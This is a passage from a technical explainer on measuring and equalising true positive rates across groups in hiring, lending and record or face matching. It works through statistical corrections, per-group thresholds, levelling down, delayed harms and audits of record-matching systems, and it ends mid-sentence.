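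Testing many subgroups creates the opposite risk, that of false alarms. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real gap exists, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64%. Sutariya and Petersen use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, in which the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the real rates were equal. With four comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and 0.05, and the auditor stops at the first failure. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, the first two gaps are significant, but the third isn't, although 0.03 would have been significant in a single test.

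Making fewer comparisons also helps. Testing each of 2,592 subgroups against everyone else takes 2,592 tests, whereas comparing every pair takes more than three million. Sutariya and Petersen let users set a minimum group size, and they warn against picking subgroups to test after seeing the results. An auditor who tests only older Black women because their rate looked bad has in effect made all the other comparisons too.

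*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap that sampling error can't explain, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. The 20-point gap in the running example would score 12 with the full data and zero with a tenth of it. Using this score avoids forcing a model to correct what may be noise. But a score of zero can mean either that the rates are close or that the auditor had too little data, so auditors should report the interval with the score.

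### Ways to state the disparity

An auditor can subtract one group's true match rate from another's, divide the lower rate by the higher, or report the lowest rate. These measures can lead to different conclusions.

| System | True positive rates | Difference | Ratio | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job classifier | 80% and 60% | 20 points | 0.75 | 60% |
| Record matcher | 33% and 23% | 10 points | 0.70 | 23% |
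| Very accurate matcher | 99% and 98% | 1 point | 0.99 | 98% |
| Very poor matcher | 5% and 5% | 0 points | 1.00 | 5% |

Shahbazi and colleagues tested the record matcher on their list of computer scientists, and the last two systems are made up. The record matcher is fairer than the job classifier when measured by difference but less fair when measured by ratio, because 10 points is a large share of a low rate. A ratio of true positive rates can also hide a disparity when both rates are high. The very accurate matcher has a ratio close to 1, yet it misses true matches twice as often in one group (2%) as in the other (1%). That may matter a great deal for a system that millions of people use.

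The Alan Turing Institute's *Equal Opportunity Difference* treats a difference of zero as perfect fairness, but a very poor matcher can achieve this if its true positive rate is equally low for every group. In practice, one matcher passed Shahbazi and colleagues' test on a set of shoe listings without finding a single true match. Checking the true positive rate of the worst group makes the failure obvious.

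The size of the gap also depends on the comparison group. Shahbazi and colleagues compare each group with the overall rate, which in the running example is 440/600, or 73%. The women's shortfall is then 13 points instead of 20, and their ratio is 0.82 instead of 0.75. This understates the gap between women and men because the overall rate includes women. Many auditors treat a ratio below 0.8 as unfair, so the classifier passes against the overall rate but fails against the men's rate.

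The 0.8 cut-off comes from the four-fifths rule, a guideline in US employment law that treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to a software library for measuring fairness, rejects the rule's use outside that setting and notes that even there a violation doesn't prove illegal discrimination. The rule's origin doesn't justify applying it to true positive rates. An auditor who wants a cut-off should base it on the harm a missed match does.

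When there are many groups, chance alone can produce a large gap between the highest and lowest measured rates. If ten groups each have 50 true matches and a real rate of 80%, that gap will be about 17 percentage points on average. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that all six summary measures they examined overstated the disparity, including the largest gap and the ratio of highest to lowest. A model can therefore look less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands only because there are more languages.

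Lum and colleagues correct for this by measuring the variance of the rates across groups and subtracting the average variance that sampling error would produce. Bootstrap intervals need a further correction because resampling adds its own noise. In simulations with 100 groups that all had the same real rate, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, while the corrected intervals contained it more than 99% of the time. On the American income data, the uncorrected intervals showed a clear disparity in true positive rates across races and across age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero.

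### When the unit is a pair

Under single counting, a pair counts toward a group if either member belongs to it. Under pairwise counting, the pair counts only toward its combination of groups, such as woman and man.

Suppose a mentoring scheme has 400 true matches between mentors and learners.

| Pair | True matches | Found | True match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two women | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| A woman and a man | 100 | 80 | 80% |
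| Two men | 200 | 180 | 90% |

Single counting gives a rate of 120/200, or 60%, for women and 260/300, or 87%, for men. Pairwise counting shows that the problem is in pairs of two women. Single counting partly hides this by adding in the mixed pairs. It is still useful for a summary and leaves more true matches in each group, but the 100 mixed pairs appear in both rates, so the rates aren't independent and the interval formula above doesn't apply.

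Pairwise counting gives no true match rate for two groups if their records can never truly match each other. In one of Shahbazi and colleagues' data sets, for example, records from different journals or conferences never described the same publication. An auditor should leave the true match rate for such a pair of groups blank rather than enter 0% or 100%. The false positive rate can still be calculated, and it measures how often the matcher wrongly joins records from the two groups.

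Because almost all pairs are non-matches, a matcher can be almost equally accurate for two groups even when it finds a much larger share of one group's true matches. Suppose two databases list the same 1,000 women, which gives a million pairs, and two other databases list the same 1,000 men. A matcher finds 950 of the men's true matches and 500 of the women's, with no false matches. Its true match rates are 95% for men and 50% for women, but its accuracy is 99.995% for men and 99.95% for women. With so many non-matches, even a low false positive rate can produce many false matches. A rate of 0.1% among 999,000 non-matching pairs produces 999 false matches, about as many as there are true ones.

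Matching systems often reduce the imbalance between matches and non-matches with blocking, a first step that discards unlikely pairs before the matcher compares the rest. An audit has to count the true matches that blocking discards. If blocking loses 100 of 1,000 true matches and the matcher finds 810 of the other 900, the system's true positive rate is 81%, even though the matcher found 90% of the true matches it received.

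Pairs can also share photographs. An auditor with five photographs of each of 50 people can form ten true pairs per person, or 500 in all. But if one person's photographs are hard to match, many of that person's pairs will fail together. At a true match rate of 90%, treating the 500 pairs as independent gives a margin of error of less than 3 percentage points. If each person's pairs always succeeded or failed together, the test would provide only 50 independent observations, and the margin would be about 8 points.

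Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, recommend using the variation in miss rates between people to estimate how many independent observations the pairs are equivalent to, then using that number in the Wilson formula. Resampling people instead of pairs also works for true match rates, but gives intervals that are too narrow when misses are rare, as they are in good face recognition systems.

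*FairEM360* (Shahbazi, Erfanian and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that draws repeated random samples from a single test set of record pairs and tests whether a gap between groups persists. This can expose a fragile result, but it can't replace a larger test set because resampling adds no new true matches.

### When group membership is missing

All of these calculations require knowing who belongs to which group, and many organisations don't record this. The most direct remedy is to ask people, but those who answer may differ from those who decline. If applicants who have faced discrimination are less willing to state their race, the audit will under-represent them.

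The alternative is to infer group membership, for example by guessing race from surnames and addresses. Wrong guesses mix the groups. Suppose the auditor in the running example misclassifies a random tenth of the suitable men as women and a random tenth of the suitable women as men. The group labelled women now contains 180 women and 40 men, and its measured rate is 140/220, or 64%. The group labelled men has a rate of 300/380, or 79%. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 15. If the guesses were no better than coin tosses, the gap would vanish. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) also describes how random errors in group labels make a classifier look fairer than it is.

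Errors related to the decision can widen the measured gap instead. Suppose the classifier accepts 80% of 400 suitable white applicants and 60% of 200 suitable Black ones. Half of the Black applicants live in mostly Black districts, where it accepts 50 of 100, and half live elsewhere, where it accepts 70 of 100. An auditor who infers race from district counts only the first half as Black. The measured rates are then 50% for applicants counted as Black and 390/500, or 78%, for those counted as white, so the gap appears to be 28 points rather than 20.

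*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) studied race inferred from names and places. It found that assigning people to a group once their probability of belonging to it passes a cut-off generally overstates disparities in decisions, by an amount that depends heavily on the cut-off. The paper's alternative weights people by their probabilities, so someone with a 70% probability of being Black adds 0.7 to the count of Black people. This method tends to understate the disparity. Running both methods can show how much the estimate depends on the method, but the real gap may not lie between the two estimates.

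More data doesn't remove this kind of error. It narrows the interval calculated from inferred groups, but around the wrong gap. Better predictions of group membership help, and *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) reports gains from adding contextual information to them. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) studies TPR gaps when information about group membership has to come from a second data set.

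A small sample of people whose group is known is especially valuable because it shows how guesses about people's group go wrong. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) combines predicted race for 150,000 people with the true race of 1,500 of them to calculate upper and lower limits for the TPR gap. For most organisations, a survey of that size is more realistic than collecting everyone's race.

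### Checking other thresholds

One matcher that Shahbazi and colleagues tested on song records was fair to every musical genre at a threshold of 0.60 but unfair to seven genres at 0.65. The test set had only 109 pairs, about a quarter of them true matches. With so few true matches in each genre, one or two extra misses could change a verdict, so results across a range of thresholds need confidence intervals as much as a single test does.

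An auditor carries out a sweep by recalculating both groups' rates at a series of thresholds, including any the organisation might plausibly adopt. Reporting the smallest gap found as the result would be misleading, because that gap is probably small partly by chance. The auditor should measure the gap at that threshold again on new data.

A group's ROC curve, which plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold, helps explain a gap between groups. In Sutariya and Petersen's chest X-ray study, the model's error rates at a single threshold differed significantly between racial groups, but the ROC curves for Black and white patients were similar, and the areas under them didn't differ significantly. The model was about equally good at ranking patients within each group, but the shared threshold fell at a different point on each curve. If one group's curve had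 been clearly lower, the model would have been worse at telling that group's positives from its negatives, and moving the threshold to match the other group's true positive rate would have given that group a higher false positive rate than the other.

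## Adjusting a classifier to equalise the rates

An employer that finds a gap in true positive rates can close it without retraining its model by keeping the scores and giving each group its own threshold. Engineers call this post-processing because it happens after training. Hardt and colleagues worked out how to do it with the smallest loss in performance, and other researchers have built the requirement of equal rates into the training itself. With either method, the solution that loses the least performance often raises one group's rate and lowers the other's.

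### One threshold for each group

The employer needs a sample of people with a score, a label it trusts and a recorded group. It then takes these steps:

1. Draw each group's ROC curve by calculating the true and false positive rates at every threshold.
2. Pick a common true positive rate, which is a horizontal line across the plot.
3. Find where the line crosses each group's curve and read off the threshold there.
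4. Add up the cost of the errors that those thresholds would cause.
5. Try other common rates and keep the cheapest.

The search is quick because the cost falls to a single minimum as the common rate rises, then climbs again. The employer can compare the costs at two trial rates, discard the part of the range beyond the one with the higher cost, and repeat. Programmers call this a ternary search.

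In the running example, the original classifier accepts 320 of 400 suitable men and 120 of 200 suitable women, along with 10% of the unsuitable people in each group. Suppose the two ROC curves also pass through the points below, and that missing a suitable person is as bad for the employer as accepting an unsuitable one.

| Common true positive rate | Unsuitable men accepted | Unsuitable women accepted | Suitable people missed | Total errors |
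|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 (2%) | 80 (10%) | 240 | 332 |
| 70% | 30 (5%) | 108 (13.5%) | 180 | 318 |
| 80% | 60 (10%) | 144 (18%) | 120 | 324 |

The original classifier makes 300 errors, and equalising the rates increases that number whichever common rate is chosen. Of these three rates, 70% adds the fewest errors, but an employer that chose it would turn away 40 suitable men whom it used to accept. A common rate of 80% produces only six more errors than 70%, and every suitable person who was accepted before would still be accepted.

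Suppose the employer chooses a true positive rate of 80%. The men's results don't change. The employer lowers the women's threshold until the classifier accepts 160 of the 200 suitable women, which raises the women's false positive rate from 10% to 18%. Their selection rate rises from 20% to 30.4%, and their precision falls from 60% to 53%.

The 40 extra suitable women benefit, and so do the 64 extra unsuitable women, if a job they can't do well counts as a benefit. The employer pays for those 64 hires, and almost half of the women it accepts are now unsuitable, compared with 16% of the men. Managers who notice this may start to doubt the 160 suitable women too. This assumes that the employer has room for 104 more people. If it doesn't, some men who would otherwise have been accepted will be rejected.

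Post-processing can also start from yes-or-no decisions, but the results are much worse. Without scores, the employer can raise the women's true positive rate only by accepting some rejected women at random. Accepting half of them would mean accepting 40 of the 80 suitable women it had missed and 360 of the 720 unsuitable women it had rejected, and the women's false positive rate would be 55% instead of 18%.

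### Why equalized odds usually needs a lottery

Equal opportunity fixes only the height of each group's point on the plot. The groups can have different false positive rates, so as long as the curves are continuous, one threshold per group is always enough. (If many people share the same score, the employer may have to draw lots among those exactly at the cut-off.)

Equalized odds also requires the false positive rates to match, so both groups must be at the same point on the ROC plot. The two groups' ROC curves may meet only at the ends, where the classifier accepts nobody or everybody. Hardt and colleagues therefore choose at random between two thresholds, which lets a group reach points below its own curve.

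Suppose the employer wants the men to have the women's original rates of 60% and 10%. It could set a strict threshold that accepts 224 of the 400 suitable men and 6 of the 600 unsuitable ones, and then give each remaining man a 1 in 11 chance of acceptance. This lottery adds 16 suitable men and 54 unsuitable ones, bringing the totals to 240 and 60. The classifier now satisfies equalized odds, but only because the employer has made it worse at distinguishing suitable men from unsuitable ones.

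### How close the result is to the best possible

A theorem supports post-processing, although the method looks crude next to redesigning the model. Let R* be the best possible score, the true probability that a person is positive given their features and group. Hardt and colleagues prove that the classifier with the lowest expected loss under equal opportunity or equalized odds can be computed from R* and the person's group alone.

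The proof starts with any classifier that uses all the features and satisfies the criterion. A second classifier gives each applicant the decision that the first makes on another person, drawn at random from those with the same R* and group. R* contains everything the features reveal about the label, so the two classifiers have the same true and false positive rates in each group. The second therefore also satisfies the criterion and has the same expected loss, although it uses only R* and the group.

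A real score R only approximates R*. For errors that cost between 0 and 1, the theorem then gives

expected cost ≤ cost of the best fair classifier + 2√2 · d(R, R*)

The value d is the largest difference between the shares of people whom the two scores place above the same threshold. The shares are compared at every threshold, separately for the actual positives and negatives of each group. If d is one percentage point, the post-processed classifier's average loss per person is at most about 0.028 higher than that of the best fair classifier.

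The factor 2√2 comes from geometry. Switching from R* to R moves the true and false positive rates by at most d each, so a point on the ROC curve moves by at most √2·d. Finding one point that both groups can reach may increase this distance to 2d, and converting the distance into a loss multiplies it by at most √2.

Nobody can calculate d in practice, because nobody knows R*. The bound also compares the result with the best fair classifier for the available features, which may itself be poor. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend post-processing only when the decision maker can no longer get better features or more data.

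### The credit-score study

Their credit-score study compared five ways of setting thresholds for Asian, Black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white borrowers. The lender broke even at a repayment rate of 82%, which implies that lending to a defaulter cost it about 4.6 times as much as refusing a good borrower.

| Policy | Thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | One per race, at the score where 82% of that group don't default | 100% |
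| Race blind | One for everybody, at the score where 82% don't default overall | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One per race, approving the same share of non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two per race, with a lottery between them | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One per race, approving the same share of everyone | 69.8% |

The lender lost less than a quarter as much profit under equal opportunity as under demographic parity. The scores predicted default best for white people, and under equal opportunity the lender could still use that extra accuracy. Equalized odds prevented this and made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters of every race. Demographic parity reversed the original disparity, so that Black non-defaulters qualified more easily than others. The scores are more than twenty years old, so the percentages are not a forecast of what a lender would lose today.

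### Putting the requirement into the training

Separate thresholds work only if the decision maker knows each person's group when it decides. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that uses group membership only during training. The method turns fair classification into a series of ordinary training runs in which some errors count more than others.

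After each run, the algorithm measures the gap and changes the weights. If the model misses too many suitable women, the next run might count each missed woman as 1.5 errors and each missed man as 0.75. The total weight stays the same, because adding 0.5 for each of 200 women offsets subtracting 0.25 for each of 400 men. After many runs, the final system is a weighted collection of the trained models, and it picks one at random for each applicant.

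Some organisations won't accept a decision that depends on which model the system randomly draws. They can instead search a grid of weights for a single good model, but this soon becomes impractical as the number of groups grows. With four groups, a grid search for equalized odds has six dimensions.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that their method comes close to the lowest error that any fair mixture of the chosen kind of model can achieve. The possible gap on new data typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of people with the relevant label in each group, so having four times as many suitable women in the sample would halve their part of the uncertainty. The method covers most criteria based on error rates, but not predictive parity or calibration, which depend on whom the classifier accepts or how it scores people.

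They compared the reductions approach with post-processing on data about American incomes, reoffending, law students' bar exam results and Dutch occupations. The data sets covered between 7,918 and 60,420 people, and a quarter of each served as the test set. Post-processing removed the disparity to within statistical error, but it sometimes made more classification errors than the reductions approach at a similarly small disparity. Most methods reduced disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch data, where errors rose the most in relative terms.

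This doesn't contradict the theorem about post-processing, because real scores can be far from R*. The experiment tested equalized odds and demographic parity, but not equal opportunity alone. It also gave every method access to group membership at decision time, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the reductions approach loses without that information, which is when an employer would most want to use that approach.

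### Capping the costlier error

Equal opportunity doesn't limit false positives, which may be a bank's main concern. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, let the bank cap both the share of defaulters it approves and the TPR gap, then reject as few good borrowers as possible within those limits. They prefer a cap to weighting each type of error because weights are hard to justify, whereas a regulator or a bank can usually say how much risk it will tolerate.

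They illustrate this with two groups of equal size, in which half the people are qualified. Scores average 4 for qualified people and 0 for unqualified ones, but are three times as spread out in group B as in group A. The true positive rates below follow from this set-up.

| Rule | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Overall false positive rate | TPR for A | TPR for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 2.00 | 2.00 | 13.8% | 98% | 75% |
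| False positives capped at 10% | 2.56 | 2.56 | 10% | 93% | 68% |
| The same cap, and a gap of at most 10 points | 3.20 | 2.53 | 10% | 79% | 69% |

The last rule meets both requirements, but hardly anyone in group B benefits. Nearly all of the change comes from missing more of the qualified people in group A. B's threshold can't fall much further, because B's false positive rate is already close to 20% and the overall rate would exceed the 10% cap.

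To apply the method to real data, Fan and colleagues use half the sample to train a score and the other half to set the thresholds. They first choose thresholds high enough that each group's false positive rate is very likely to stay under the cap. This takes a minimum number of unqualified people, n, in each group's second half:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Here α is the cap and δ is the accepted chance of breaking it. If both are 5%, n is 59. The algorithm then searches for higher thresholds that are also very likely to keep the gap within its limit, and picks the pair that misses the fewest qualified people. Since this second step can only raise thresholds, it can't increase the number of qualified people found in the worse-served group.

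| | Separate thresholds | Reductions approach | Capped false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Scores, labels and groups, even as totals | Everyone's features, label and group, for repeated training | A training half, and a second half with enough people of each group and label |
| Group membership at decision time | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Guarantee | Near the lowest cost if the score is near the best possible | Near the lowest error for that kind of model, with a gap that shrinks as data grow | Keeps the cap with a chosen probability, and the gap limit with roughly a chosen probability in large samples |

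Engineers use related adjustments elsewhere, such as calibrating a record matcher's scores or re-ranking a list of recommendations.

### Closing the gap by serving one group worse

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call it levelling down when a method closes a gap by making the better-served group worse off. They imagine a lung cancer screening system that misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The designers first reclassify some borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to extra scans. At some point the extra false alarms become unacceptable, but a gap remains. The designers can remove it by reclassifying borderline white patients as low risk, but this leaves more white patients undiagnosed without helping any Black patients.

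This can happen without any designer intending it. Any common rate satisfies equal opportunity, so engineers usually let the algorithm pick the most accurate one. Changing a borderline decision reduces accuracy only slightly, and both groups have borderline cases. Moving both groups' rates towards the middle, as with the common rate of 70% in the running example, therefore loses less accuracy than raising one group's rate all the way to the other's. The balanced weights in the reductions approach have a similar effect, since they reduce the penalty for missing a suitable man.

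Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran standard examples from two popular software toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Enforcing equal true positive rates with Fairlearn on American income data raised the rate for women and lowered it for men. The loss would not have shown in the usual reports, which give only the difference between the groups. The worst cases came from computer vision, where Zietlow and colleagues found that most fairness methods lowered average recall in every group.

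As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which set a floor for every group instead of requiring equality. Suppose the employer in the running example sets a floor of 70%, raising the women's rate to 70% and leaving the men's at 80%. This produces 308 errors, compared with 318 if both rates are 70%. The floor is better for the men and the employer and no worse for the women, so requiring equality seems to benefit no one here, even though only equal rates pass the test.

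The objection weakens when places are scarce. If the employer can accept only 580 people, as many as it did originally, the highest rate that men and women can share is about 72%. The men's rate then falls because women have taken some of the places, not merely to improve a statistic. The objection is stronger in medical screening, where missing a white patient's cancer rarely helps doctors find a Black patient's.

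Groups with equal miss rates can also suffer unequal harm. Ramnarayan (2018) argues in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* that wrongly refusing a loan hurts a poor applicant more than a rich one, because each dollar matters more to someone who has few. Ramnarayan proposes weighting each wrongful refusal by the harm it does. If a refusal hurts poor applicants twice as much, a lender that misses 20% of the good borrowers among the rich should miss only 10% among the poor. The lender would need a credible estimate of that harm, which is much harder to get than a count of refusals.

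### Gaps that come back

An employer can make the rates exactly equal on the sample it used to set the thresholds, but that doesn't make them equal for future applicants. With 400 suitable men and 200 suitable women in the sample and a common rate of 80%, the real gap could easily be as large as 7 percentage points in either direction. A fresh test of the same size could show a gap of 10 points. For this reason, Fan and colleagues aim to keep the gap below a small limit rather than eliminate it.

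A flexible model, such as a large neural network, can fit its training data almost perfectly, so we can learn very little from its error rates there about how it treats new people. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, Zietlow's study found that none of the computer vision methods it examined had measured error rates on held-out data. The employer should set thresholds on data that the model hasn't seen, then measure the gap on a third set.

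Changes in the population can also alter the true positive rates if they change how the scores of suitable candidates are distributed. This might happen if many suitable women now come from a training course that was absent from the data used to build the model. If twice as many women become suitable for the job but the scores of suitable women are distributed as before, the rates stay the same.

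### Mistakes in the group labels

An adjustment can still help when the data used to set it put some people in the wrong group. Suppose, as before, that a random tenth of the suitable men and women carry the wrong gender label. The employer lowers the threshold for people labelled as women until the rates appear to match. This might happen at a threshold that finds 77% of suitable women and would find 87% of suitable men. Both labelled groups then have a rate of 79%. If the employer knows everyone's true gender when it makes decisions, the real rates will be 77% for women and 80% for men, so the adjustment will have reduced the gap from 20 points to 3.

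Awasthi and colleagues prove a general version of this for equalized odds post-processing of yes-or-no decisions. The adjustment can't widen either gap if two conditions hold:

- Among people with the same true label and true group, the errors in the group labels are unrelated to the classifier's decisions.
- Among people with the same true label, the two groups' shares of wrong group labels add up to no more than 100%, and neither share is itself 100%.

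The first condition is plausible when an employer guesses gender from height and judges applicants by their grades. It fails when a bank infers race from an applicant's district and also uses the district to predict repayment. Awasthi and colleagues show that adjusting the classifier can widen the gap if the first condition is even moderately violated, or if the second is slightly violated. Such a bank should check its guesses about race before adjusting its classifier.

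### Harm to the people selected

A loan doesn't always benefit the borrower. Suppose the 1,000 women in the running example apply for loans, and that repaying raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points while defaulting lowers it by 60. The original threshold leads to 120 repayments and 80 defaults, and the women's average score rises by 1.2 points. The lower threshold adds 40 repayments and 64 defaults, and the average ends up 0.6 points below where it started.

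Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, analyse this effect over one round of lending. As a bank approves more of a group, the group's average score first rises, then falls, eventually below where it started. They assume that lending is riskier for the bank than borrowing is for the applicant, so every loan that is profitable on average also raises the borrower's expected score. Under this assumption, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score. A bank that must also equalise true positive rates can lower it by approving too many of the group's members, especially if the group is small, because overlending to a few people costs the bank less than refusing good borrowers in a large group.

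Demographic parity can do the same damage, and Liu and colleagues found cases where each criterion helps a group that the other harms. When the two groups' scores have the same shape and one is simply lower, equal opportunity usually increases lending to the lower-scoring group by less than demographic parity does. It can also result in too little lending. If a disadvantaged group has a lower selection rate but a higher true positive rate, equalising the true positive rates means lending to fewer of its members than before.

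The results depend on the model's assumption that a refusal has no effect on the applicant's score, although a person refused a loan for training or a car may lose a chance to earn more. Fairness criteria also help in more cases if the bank systematically scores a group too low. A bank that can predict how loans affect borrowers can help a group more directly by choosing the threshold that most improves the group's average score within an acceptable loss of profit.

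Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, examine when fairer lending would benefit both the lender and the disadvantaged group. They compare policies after the first round of loans has changed people's scores. One measure is a variant of equal opportunity that counts wrongly refused borrowers as a share of the whole group. If fairness means helping the worst-off group without lowering anyone's acceptance rate, a fairer policy can also reduce the lender's losses, which gives the lender a practical reason to adopt it. Losses fall when accepting disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point leaves them in a state that costs the lender less than if it had rejected them. If fairness means shrinking the gap, the lender's gain on the disadvantaged group must also outweigh its loss on the advantaged one.

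Valdrighi and colleagues also warn against judging success by the lender's accuracy. Defaults can push people's scores so low that the lender easily recognises them as bad risks next time, so its predictions can improve because its customers are worse off. A lender that adjusts its thresholds should therefore follow what happens to the extra people it accepts, as well as its own error rates.

### Legal limits on separate thresholds

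Giving women and men different thresholds may be illegal even when it closes a real gap. Liu and colleagues note that thresholds that depend on group may face legal challenges in lending. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids American employers from using different cut-off scores on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that lowered its threshold only for women, as in the running example, would seriously risk breaking this rule.

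With the reductions approach, the final system can apply the same rule to everyone without knowing their group. This looks safer, but a flexible model can still infer gender or race from other features and treat the groups differently. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite research by Lohaus and colleagues in which several methods for enforcing demographic parity made statistically indistinguishable decisions about individuals. A court might look at that effect rather than the list of inputs, and even a neutral rule can face a disparate impact claim if it excludes one group much more often.

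An employer that can't use separate thresholds can lower the threshold for everybody. If the new threshold accepts 77% of suitable women and 87% of suitable men, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10 and no suitable person loses a place, but the employer accepts more unsuitable people of both sexes. Short work trials for all borderline applicants can also raise the women's true positive rate, with fewer unsuitable people accepted than under a lower threshold.

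## Checking systems that match records or faces

Whether two records or photographs belong to the same person is a matter of fact, so an auditor can trust the true labels more than in hiring. The main difficulty is that a system can find true matches equally often in every group and still make far more false matches in one.

### Academics in China and Germany

Shahbazi and colleagues ran what they call the first comprehensive fairness audit of ready-made record matchers. Of the 13 matchers they tested, one followed hand-written rules, seven used classical machine learning methods such as random forests, and five used neural networks. Six of the eight data sets were standard benchmarks, in which the groups were mostly categories such as music genres, journals and camera brands. Privacy concerns keep most real records about people out of public data sets, so the researchers built the other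 two from real names and artificial typing errors.

One of these is the list described earlier of computer science academics who work in China or Germany. The matchers had to link each academic's record to its garbled copy using only a full name and a country. About 2,300 of the 1.08 million pairs in the test were true matches.

| Matcher | True match rate, China | True match rate, Germany | Precision, China | Precision, Germany |
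|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditto (neural) | 59% | 85% | 77% | 94% |
| MCAN (neural) | 40% | 70% | 86% | 94% |
| GNEM (neural) | 78% | 90% | 83% | 92% |
| Random forest | 96% | 89% | 98% | 99% |
| Logistic regression | 95% | 88% | 93% | 100% |
| Naive Bayes | 99% | 99% | 3% | 58% |

Ditto missed 41% of the true matches among academics in China and 15% among those in Germany. The test included too many true matches for chance to explain a gap that large.

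Shahbazi and colleagues blame similar names, which cause errors in both directions. Ditto joined the records of Qingming Huang and Qing-Hu Huang, who are different people. In the opposite error, a matcher failed to link LinLin Shen to the garbled copy "Linlin phen". Where many people's names differ by only a letter or two, a small difference is weak evidence of a typing error. A matcher that accepts small differences will join different people, and a stricter one will miss people whose names contain typing errors. More information, such as a date of birth, would help with both errors.

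Similar names can't be the whole explanation, though, because every matcher worked with the same names. All five neural matchers found a smaller share of the true matches in China than in Germany. Of the six classical matchers with results, five found a larger share in China and the sixth found equal shares. Shahbazi and colleagues suspect that the neural matchers lose information when they combine a record's fields into one block of text, and that their pretrained language models add their own biases.

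Replacing Ditto with the random forest would turn a 26-point gap into a 7-point gap in the other direction. It would also raise the true match rate and precision for both groups, so it makes sense to try other matchers before adjusting the scores of a poor one.

The random forest isn't the best choice for every kind of record, and no matcher was unfair on every data set. The classical matchers failed badly on shoe and camera descriptions, which are free text. They can also rely too heavily on a field that identifies most records. Titles usually identify a publication, so one of them treated different articles called "guest editorial" as the same article. Surnames could cause the same error in a community where a few are very common.

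The typing errors in this test were also random and equally likely in both groups. Real files contain surnames that changed on marriage and names that clerks transliterated in different ways. Such inconsistencies may affect one group far more than another, so an organisation should audit a matcher on its own records.

### Equal true match rates with unequal false matches

The naive Bayes matcher, which treats each clue as independent of the others, satisfies equal opportunity almost perfectly, finding 99% of the true matches in both groups. But only 3% of its matches among academics in China are correct. For every 1,000 true matches there, it would find 990 and add about 32,000 false ones, compared with about 700 false ones in Germany.

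Part of this difference comes from the design of the test. To make the German group smaller, Shahbazi and colleagues removed 80% of the non-matching pairs that involved an academic in Germany, which also removed most of the chances for a false match. Adding similar pairs back would multiply the false matches in Germany by about five and lower precision there to about 22%. The matcher would still be much worse for academics in China, and it would be of little use for either group.

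Their other data set about people imitates a no-fly list. The names come from the criminal records behind the COMPAS dispute. Black people made up 52% of the list but only 20% of the passengers, and everyone else was white. The classical matchers made no errors at all. The neural ones did worse:

| Matcher | True match rate, Black | True match rate, white | Wrong alerts, Black | Wrong alerts, white |
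|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMatcher | 89% | 86% | 20% | 18% |
| Ditto | 76% | 82% | 31% | 22% |
| GNEM | 84% | 84% | 17% | 9% |
| HierMatcher | 72% | 74% | 22% | 16% |
| MCAN | 54% | 57% | 19% | 5% |

The rate of wrong alerts is the share of declared matches that are false, or 1 minus precision. GNEM found 84% of the listed people in each group, but its alerts were wrong almost twice as often for Black passengers as for white passengers.

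The test contained about 475 true matches. Even if they were split evenly between the groups, the margin of error on a gap in true match rates would be about 7 points, so none of the five gaps is clearly different from zero. The difference in wrong alerts is harder to attribute to chance, at least for MCAN, where it is 14 points.

Over-representation on the list is a plausible explanation. The more people from one group are on the list, the more likely an innocent passenger from that group is to have a name similar to one of theirs. Ditto, for instance, matched James Brown with "Samanthai Browne". Shahbazi and colleagues conclude that Black passengers are much more likely to be kept off a flight by mistake. The figures suggest this but don't measure it, because they give the share of alerts that are wrong, not the share of innocent passengers who trigger an alert.

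### Gaps that depend on the threshold

For the matcher Ditto, the number of unfair genres rose from zero to seven when the threshold for song records rose from 0.60 to 0.65. The small test set probably exaggerated that jump. On a set of publications with about 440 true matches, Ditto was the only matcher for which moving the threshold changed the number of groups with unfair true match rates.

Larger tests show the same problem in a milder form. Moslemi (2024), in *Threshold-Independent Fair Matching through Score Calibration*, compared matchers on product records from Amazon and Google, treating Microsoft's products as the minority group. As the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, HierMatcher's gap in true match rates fell from 33 points to 11, while DeepMatcher's rose from 17 to 21.

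Moslemi and Milani (2024), in *Reducing Biases in Record Matching Through Scores Calibration*, therefore measure the bias of the score itself. If TPRₐ(θ) and TPR_b(θ) are the two groups' true match rates at threshold θ, then

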